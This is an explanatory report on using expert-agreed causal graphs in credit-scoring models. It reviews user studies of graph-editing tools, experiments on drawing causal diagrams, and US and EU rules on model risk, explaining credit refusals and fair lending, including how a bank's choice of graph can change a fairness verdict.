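| Changes to inputs that had no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| Changes to all inputs | 12.74 | 10.21 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.34 | 6.11 |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 5.08 | 5.96 |

With the graph, people made 47% fewer changes to inputs that didn't matter. This is fairly good evidence that they understood which inputs mattered, although nobody asked them to predict the model's output directly. SHAP also showed participants that these inputs had no importance, but some changed them anyway because they suspected an indirect or delayed effect.

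The other outcomes did not clearly improve. Trust was no higher with the graph, which Hoque and Mueller attribute to participants' earlier bad experiences with automated systems. The difference in the total number of changes could be due to chance, and people were no faster. They seem to have used the changes they saved to experiment with the inputs that did matter. With only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in performance.

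In this experiment, the graph was also the model, because the software calculated its predictions by following the arrows. If a model departs from the agreed graph, as the lender's may when utilisation is poorly measured, an officer who studies the graph could wrongly predict what the model will do.

Three machine-learning researchers also used the full tool to build a causal model and called the tool comprehensive. They had nothing to compare it with, so their praise is evidence that experts liked the tool but doesn't show that it helped them. They warned that lay users need to be told that an arrow may hold for one task but not in general.

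### Editing the graph

*D-BIAS* (2022) describes a tool that gives users more control. They first correct a causal graph drawn by the PC algorithm, then delete or weaken the arrows they consider unfair, and the software generates a new dataset to match the edited graph. If users follow this order, their beliefs about what causes what stay separate from their rules about what is fair.

Ten people, eight of them graduate students, tried *D-BIAS*, a graph-based tool, on census data about income. They also tried a mock-up that removed bias at the press of a button, with results preset to match the best that *D-BIAS* could achieve. Participants rated *D-BIAS* higher for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding.

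The extra trust can't have come from better results, because the mock-up's results were at least as good. It may have come from seeing the graph or from being able to change it, but the study can't separate the two because the mock-up offered neither. One participant said of the graph-based tool, "It feels like I have a say". This gives some support to causaLens' claim that taking part builds trust, but it is also a reason for caution, since people may trust a system more because they helped shape it, whether or not it works better. The accountability rating calls for similar caution, because one of its two questions asked whether the credit or blame belonged to the system or to the participant, so it measured how responsible people felt.

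Two of the ten participants worried about what a biased user could do. In the paper's example, strengthening the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income cut the share of women with high incomes in the data from 12% to 1% and raised the share of men with high incomes from 31% to 38%.

CELLens, a more recent tool, lets biologists edit the causal graph behind a virtual cell, a machine-learning model that simulates how a cell's genes respond to changes. In *Human-Guided Causal Knowledge Injection for Virtual Cells*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed five experts, all of whom were positive about the tool. But three had helped to develop it over the previous year. Only one had worked through the case study, with the researchers operating the software, while the other four had a 30-minute introduction to the tool and the case study. The interviews had no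 comparison group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how well biologists would manage the tool on their own.

The case study did include a test of the model. The expert, who believed that more photosynthesis should increase the activity of a group of biosynthesis genes, regrouped some genes and added the missing arrow. In the original model, simulating more photosynthesis had lowered the group's average activity from 0.156 to 0.131. In the retrained model, it raised the average to 0.162, as the expert expected. The edits therefore changed the model's behaviour, but the model's agreement with the expert who edited it is weak evidence that the expert was right. Earlier research on rice did support one of the links between individual genes that the expert found with the tool.

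### Does drawing a graph change how people reason?

Researchers have run controlled experiments on drawing causal graphs, though not with predictive models. Liefgreen and Lagnado (2021), in *The role of causal models in evaluating simple and complex legal explanations*, told people about a mother accused of killing her baby son, who had three injuries. The prosecution said that smothering had caused all three. The defence attributed one to the autopsy, one to the attempts to resuscitate him and one to a natural illness. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to only read the case or to also draw the explanations as causal graphs. Everyone then chose the better explanation.

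| | Chose the defence | Chose the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, reading only | 65 | 43 |
| Experiment 1, drawing | 42 | 64 |
| Experiment 2, reading only | 67 | 43 |
| Experiment 2, drawing | 36 | 68 |

In both experiments, drawing reversed which explanation the majority chose. People who drew were also much more likely to say they chose an explanation because it was simpler and more probable. In the first experiment, 39 of them gave this reason, compared with nine of those who only read.

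Nobody knows whether they reasoned better, because the case contained no probabilities. Liefgreen and Lagnado say one cause is arguably more likely than three if all else is equal, but it often isn't. If smothering occurs in one such case in 10,000, and each of the three innocent causes occurs independently in one in ten, all three occur together in one case in 1,000. That makes them ten times as likely as smothering before anyone examines the injuries. A graph with one cause on one side and three on the other can therefore make the prosecution's case look stronger than it is.

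The layout of the drawing was also related to the verdict. In the first experiment, all seven people who drew a separate graph for each injury sided with the defence, as did 72% of the 25 who drew separate graphs in the second. In such a drawing, smothering appears three times and no longer looks simpler. People who already favoured the defence may have been more likely to choose this layout. But the order of the evidence also affected the layout, so whoever runs a bank's graph-drawing session could unintentionally influence its conclusions.

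The people who drew had also received training and probably spent longer thinking about the case. In *Drawing conclusions*, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2023) more fairly compared people who drew the evidence with people who described it. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, those who drew still preferred simpler explanations, so extra effort probably doesn't fully explain the preference.

The BARD experiments provide better evidence that building a graph can improve answers, because their problems had correct solutions. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, individuals using BARD outscored people with general training in probabilistic reasoning by 0.8 standard deviations, which Korb and colleagues call a large effect. However, the software did the calculations, and participants could use its results when writing the explanations that earned some of the marks. The higher scores therefore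 do not show how much people understood without the tool.

A bank can't judge people's understanding from their drawings either, because some people evidently know more than they draw. In *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, people's drawings of how everyday objects such as a flashlight work included 4.69 causal links on average, while answers to questions about interventions produced 6.96. The questions recovered more of the true links for all four objects, but also produced more false ones for three of them. A sparse graph from a credit officer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the officer knows little.

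The claim that matters most to a bank is that people who help build a graph can predict the resulting model better than people who only receive the finished graph. No published experiment seems to have tested this. A bank could do so by randomly assigning staff to help build the graph, to study the finished graph for the same length of time, or to read the model's ordinary documentation. Everyone would then predict the model's output for the same applicants, including some unusual ones and some for whom the model departs from the agreed graph.

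With one question per person, the bank would need about 150 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%. Asking each person twenty questions would reduce that number considerably. The bank should also ask how much people trust the model. If those who built the graph trust the model more but predict its decisions no better, they are poorly placed to catch its mistakes.

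## Does an agreed graph make a model accountable?

Accountability means that a named party has to explain a decision, face review by someone who can demand changes, and correct mistakes. An agreed causal graph may help with all of this, and people who help to draw it may feel responsible for the model built on it, but neither the graph nor that feeling obliges anyone to act. The obligation has to come from the law, a supervisor or the bank's own rules.

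| Rule | Who has to answer | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Bank | Bank supervisor | Current, but not enforceable in itself |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Developer of the system and the bank that uses it | National authority | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Company that makes the automated decision | Applicant | In force |
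| US rules on refusing credit (Regulation B) | Lender | Applicant | In force |

None of these rules asks for a causal graph, so a bank that draws one has to work out which duties it helps with.

### What US bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, three US agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance banks had based their model reviews on since 2011. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but the agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models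 at the same time.

SR 26-2 gives some support to human-guided discovery. The agencies welcome input from the people who use a model, because they know the business, and expect managers to question assumptions when results surprise them. They also want banks to document assumptions and qualitative judgements, and list comparing alternative assumptions as a useful test. A meeting in which credit officers debate the arrows in a causal graph would fit this description well.

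Input from users doesn't replace effective challenge, though. The agencies want challengers to have enough independence to stay objective, as well as expertise and the standing to get a model changed. They also recommend naming the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life and watching for conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who validate them.

When a model's design depends heavily on expert judgement, the agencies recommend evaluating that judgement through outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. This only partly works for a causal graph. The lender's three graphs fit the data equally well, so comparing predicted and actual defaults can't show whether the credit officer drew the arrows in the right direction. To find out, the lender would have to act on the graph, for example by lowering some borrowers'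 utilisation, and see what happened.

Outcomes analysis also covers only the people the bank approved. To check its beliefs about the others, the bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If the model predicts that 19 of 100 such applicants will default and only 5 do, the model is wrong about them, and the experts behind it may be too.

The guidance leaves two gaps. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model that turns away people who would have repaid is a problem mainly if it costs the bank money. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would cover a credit model but not the language model that suggested half the arrows in its causal graph. The agencies let each bank's own governance determine the controls for such tools, and the OCC has announced a request for information on how banks use AI.

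### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data and keep technical documentation that covers the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. The system must also keep logs and allow human oversight. A bank that uses the system must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. An agreed graph could supply a good part of the documentation, since it is largely a list of assumptions.

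These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses. According to the law firm Cooley, specialised supervisors will still do most of the enforcement for financial institutions.

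The duties do not apply to a system already in use on that date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives banks an incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected. If a bank finds in 2028 that an arrow in the graph is wrong, correcting it and retraining the model might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them. The new regulation postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, though not the right itself. As a result, the right probably has little effect on credit decisions before December 2027.

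### Explaining a refusal

European applicants already have a right to an explanation under data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

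The scoring company had told her that it weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested she was creditworthy, even though the phone company had refused her because of the score it received. The EU Court of Justice held that the scoring company would have to explain how it reached the actual result.

A bank could make a similar mistake with an agreed graph. Suppose the graph is income → utilisation → default, but the bank's monthly readings of utilisation are wrong for some borrowers, so the model has learned to use income directly. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 17%.

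| Applicant | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high recorded utilisation | 19% | Refused |
| Same applicant with a high income | 15% | Approved |
| Same applicant with low recorded utilisation | 7% | Approved |

The agreed graph has no arrow from income to default, so an explanation based on it would mention only utilisation. That explanation would be false, because a higher income alone would have changed the decision. The law concerns the model's own graph, and an explanation from the agreed graph is accurate only if the bank has made the model follow it. If the bank removed income from the model, every applicant with high recorded utilisation would have a predicted risk of 18%, and utilisation would be the only reason for the decision.

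US law leads to the same conclusion. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered and include every principal reason. One accepted way to pick the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. If income is one of these, the lender has to disclose it, whatever the experts agreed about income and default.

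The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write only "length of residence". It must disclose a factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A US bank can therefore comply without any causal account of default.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about how these rules apply to complex algorithms, both withdrawn in May 2025. In one, the CFPB had warned lenders not to tick a reason on its sample form if it wasn't the real reason. The regulation still requires accurate reasons, so the withdrawal didn't change lenders' duty to give them.

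### What a graph adds to a review

A graph is more useful to a reviewer than to an applicant. It records assumptions that a model's designers might otherwise never write down, such as that income has no direct effect on default. A validator can then look up who made the assumption and ask that person about it.

The validator can also test the assumption. In the lender's misrecorded data, borrowers with the same recorded utilisation default more often if their income is low, which contradicts the assumption. With 1,000 borrowers, differences this large would occur by chance almost half the time, so the validator would have no grounds to object. With 10,000 borrowers in the same proportions, they would occur by chance less than once in 1,000, and the bank would have to explain them.

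Some important choices don't appear in the graph. An executive at the bank decided to refuse applicants above 17%. Raising the limit to 20% would approve the applicant in the table without changing any arrows. The executive is at least as accountable for that refusal as the officer who drew the arrow from utilisation to default.

Under SR 26-2, a bank that buys a model from a vendor should understand the model's design, data and reasoning, although the vendor may keep some of this secret. Discovery software bought from a vendor poses a similar problem, because a graph from a proprietary algorithm would show a validator which causal links the software found but not how it found them. causaLens predicts that graphs will speed up governance reviews, but a faster review is an improvement only if the reviewers still find the mistakes.

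### When everyone drew the graph

Wide participation in drawing the graph, which causaLens presents as an advantage, helps to collect knowledge but can make responsibility harder to assign. If a credit officer, a data scientist and an executive all contributed, each can blame the others when the model fails, and there may be nobody in particular to defend a decision they all approved.

The bank could record an author for each arrow, but authorship is not always clear. The credit officer told the data scientist that income affects utilisation, and from this the PC algorithm inferred that utilisation affects default, which the officer never said. If the bank spends £40,000 on lowering utilisation and defaults don't fall, it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible for the second arrow, and odd to hold the algorithm responsible. Votes cause a similar problem, since an arrow can enter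 the graph with the support of three people out of nine. And if nobody thought of including divorce, the missing arrow has no author.

The record should therefore show whether each arrow came from a person, the data or a rule, and which answers it depends on. Punishing officers for arrows that turn out to be wrong would still be a mistake, because their colleagues would learn to answer "don't know" to everything and the bank would lose the knowledge it set out to collect.

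Separating responsibility for giving information from responsibility for deciding to use it makes more sense. The experts are responsible for being honest about what they know and how they know it. One named executive accepts the graph, including whatever it leaves out, and is responsible for the decision to build a model on it. This fits the agencies' advice to name the people responsible for each stage, and it largely meets the objection, as long as the executive can refuse to sign and understands what the signature covers.

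That last condition is hard to meet with a large graph. In Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments, full diagrams with 12 variables didn't help people make better decisions, and an executive who can't use a diagram can't really vouch for it. The bank could instead give the executive a short list of the arrows that would change a decision if they were wrong, with the evidence for each. For the utilisation programme, the list would contain only the arrow from utilisation to default.

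### When the reviewer drew the graph

A validator who helped draw the graph has to review their own work. Suppose they argued for leaving out the arrow from income to default. If the data later suggest the arrow belongs there, they have to tell the bank that both they and the model were wrong. Most people would first look for another explanation, such as a bad sample.

SR 26-2 makes independence part of effective challenge. A defender of joint drawing could respond that, under the same guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation, and that the agencies encourage developers and users to test models together. But reviewers can be rigorous about the rest of a model and still fail to question the assumptions they argued for.

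Excluding validators completely also has a drawback, because they would miss the discussion of what "income" means and might learn about the overwritten income field only after the bank had built the model. A reasonable compromise is to let them attend and ask questions, but not propose arrows or vote. They could draw their own graph from the same list of variables before they see the agreed one. The experts would then have to explain in writing every difference between the two graphs.

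The bank can also check how well its reviewers find mistakes. Suppose it plants five errors in a copy of the graph, such as reversed arrows, and the validator finds two of them along with four genuine errors. If genuine errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the validator is catching 40% of them, and the graph probably contained about ten genuine errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot, in which case the true number is higher.

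Small lenders may not have staff to spare for a separate review. The guidance allows them to do less, and they can hire an outside reviewer, who will have less at stake in the graph but may want to be hired again. In either case, if a validator has approved twenty graphs without changing an arrow, the experts may be remarkably good or nobody may be challenging them. The best sign of effective challenge is that reviewers have sometimes got a graph changed.

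### Choosing the graph that clears the bank

The most serious objection concerns fairness, because the same lending record can look fair or unfair depending on the graph. Suppose a bank approves 90% of applicants in high-paid jobs and 40% of those in low-paid jobs. In group A, 80% of applicants have high-paid jobs, and in group B only 20% do. The approval rates are

- group A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%
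- group B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

Group A is ahead by 30 percentage points, but there is no gap among people with the same type of job. Both figures are correct, so an advocate for group B can quote the first and the bank can quote the second.

Suppose group A is married and group B is not. US law forbids lenders from discriminating by marital status. Perhaps marital status affects the job because employers prefer married people, or the job affects marital status because people with good jobs are more likely to marry. A team that never thought about jobs might leave them out of the graph.

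| Graph | Effect of marital status on approval | Verdict if the bank may use job | Verdict if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status → job → approval | 30 points, all through job | Fair | Unfair |
| Marital status ← job → approval | None | Fair | Fair |
| Marital status → approval (no job) | 30 points, all direct | Unfair | Unfair |

(The verdicts assume a rule that counts only the effects of marital status. Plečko and Bareinboim's method can also prohibit associations that come from background factors, and the second graph would then fail if the bank may not use job.)

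The first two graphs belong to the same equivalence class, so no amount of data on the three variables can distinguish them. A bank that would fail under the first graph can adopt the second, which will pass every independence test that a validator runs. The bank can do this without falsifying anything, by finding one of the many experts who sincerely believe that good jobs lead to marriage.

The absence of a gap within each type of job doesn't prove that the bank treats people equally either. Suppose employers also check credit records, and hire married people with blemished records but unmarried people only if their records are clean. Half of the married applicants in high-paid jobs then have clean records, compared with all of the unmarried ones. If the bank approves all the married applicants with clean records and 80% of those with blemished ones, its approval rate for married applicants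 in these jobs is 90%. It also approves 90% of the unmarried applicants, but every one of them has a clean record. Among applicants with clean records, the unmarried are 10 points behind, and a graph without credit records hides this. (The job is a collider here, since both marital status and the credit record affect it.)

This happens with discovery algorithms as well as with experts. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022) compared several algorithms on simulated data and on datasets common in fairness research. The algorithms produced different graphs from the same data, and even slight differences between graphs could change the conclusion about discrimination. In Kareem and Çeliktaş's simulated audit of a lender, leaving one arrow out of the graph let a discriminatory model pass.

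A bank can exploit this by trying several algorithms and reporting only the most favourable result. If each of five algorithms had a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a discriminatory model, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would clear it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real algorithms share some errors, so the true figure would be lower, but the audit would still be much easier to pass.

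### What would limit the choice

Even before causal graphs, banks could pick a favourable answer by quoting the approval gap among people with the same job instead of the overall gap. With a graph, the bank must at least commit to a reason that an outsider can dispute, such as the claim that jobs affect marital status. This is a fair defence of graphs, but it works only if the outsider can see which other graphs the bank considered.

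The bank should therefore fix the graph, the algorithm and the list of permitted routes before it calculates any approval gap, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team. If several graphs remain plausible, it should report the result under each. In the marriage example, it would report the effect of marital status on approval as "between 0 and 30 points, depending on whether marital status affects the job". That is less reassuring than "0 points", but a supervisor can see which assumption to ask about. The bank could then look for evidence on that arrow, such as whether applicants got their high-paid jobs before or after they married. The dates wouldn't prove whether marital status affects the job, since employers may also favour people who are about to marry, but they would rule out some explanations.

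The people who draw the graph shouldn't decide whether the bank may use the job at all, because that is a question of rules, not beliefs about borrowers. In the US, one such rule was the "effects test", which had been part of Regulation B since 1977, according to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. It meant that a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful if it hit one group much harder than another, even if the lender meant no harm. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that a rule issued in April 2026 removed the test and that, in the agency's view, the law never recognised this kind of liability. The rule drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

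So federal credit rules now permit the route through the job unless the bank deliberately uses the job as a stand-in for marital status. This may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

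States can also take a different view. New Jersey has adopted its own rule on neutral criteria with unequal effects, and mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down. They argue that the rule pushes them towards considering race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could therefore use the same graph and model in two states and get different verdicts. If it has kept its causal beliefs separate from the list of permitted routes, it only has to change the list.

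### Who can get the model changed

Rejected applicants have the strongest reason to look for a causal graph that counts against the bank, but they are unlikely to see one. US applicants get a short list of factors. EU applicants can ask how the bank used their data, but that right doesn't entitle them to the causal graph behind the model. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The authority or court could at least examine the graph on the applicant's behalf.

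For decisions made entirely by software, EU law generally also lets applicants put their case to a person and contest the result. Suppose a woman shows that the bank misread her utilisation because she paid off her card the day after the monthly reading. An employee can reverse the refusal, but the model will treat the next applicant in her position the same way. The US notice rule includes no equivalent right to human review.

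For a reversed decision to lead to a better model, the bank has to link complaints to its graph. If 30 of 50 successful complaints in a year concern the utilisation reading, the executive who signed for the graph should have to explain why the bank still relies on it. Correcting the model is technically manageable, since Russo and Toni's networks already let experts delete an arrow and retrain. But only people the bank invites can edit the graph, so an applicant who has found a real mistake still depends on one of them to act on it.
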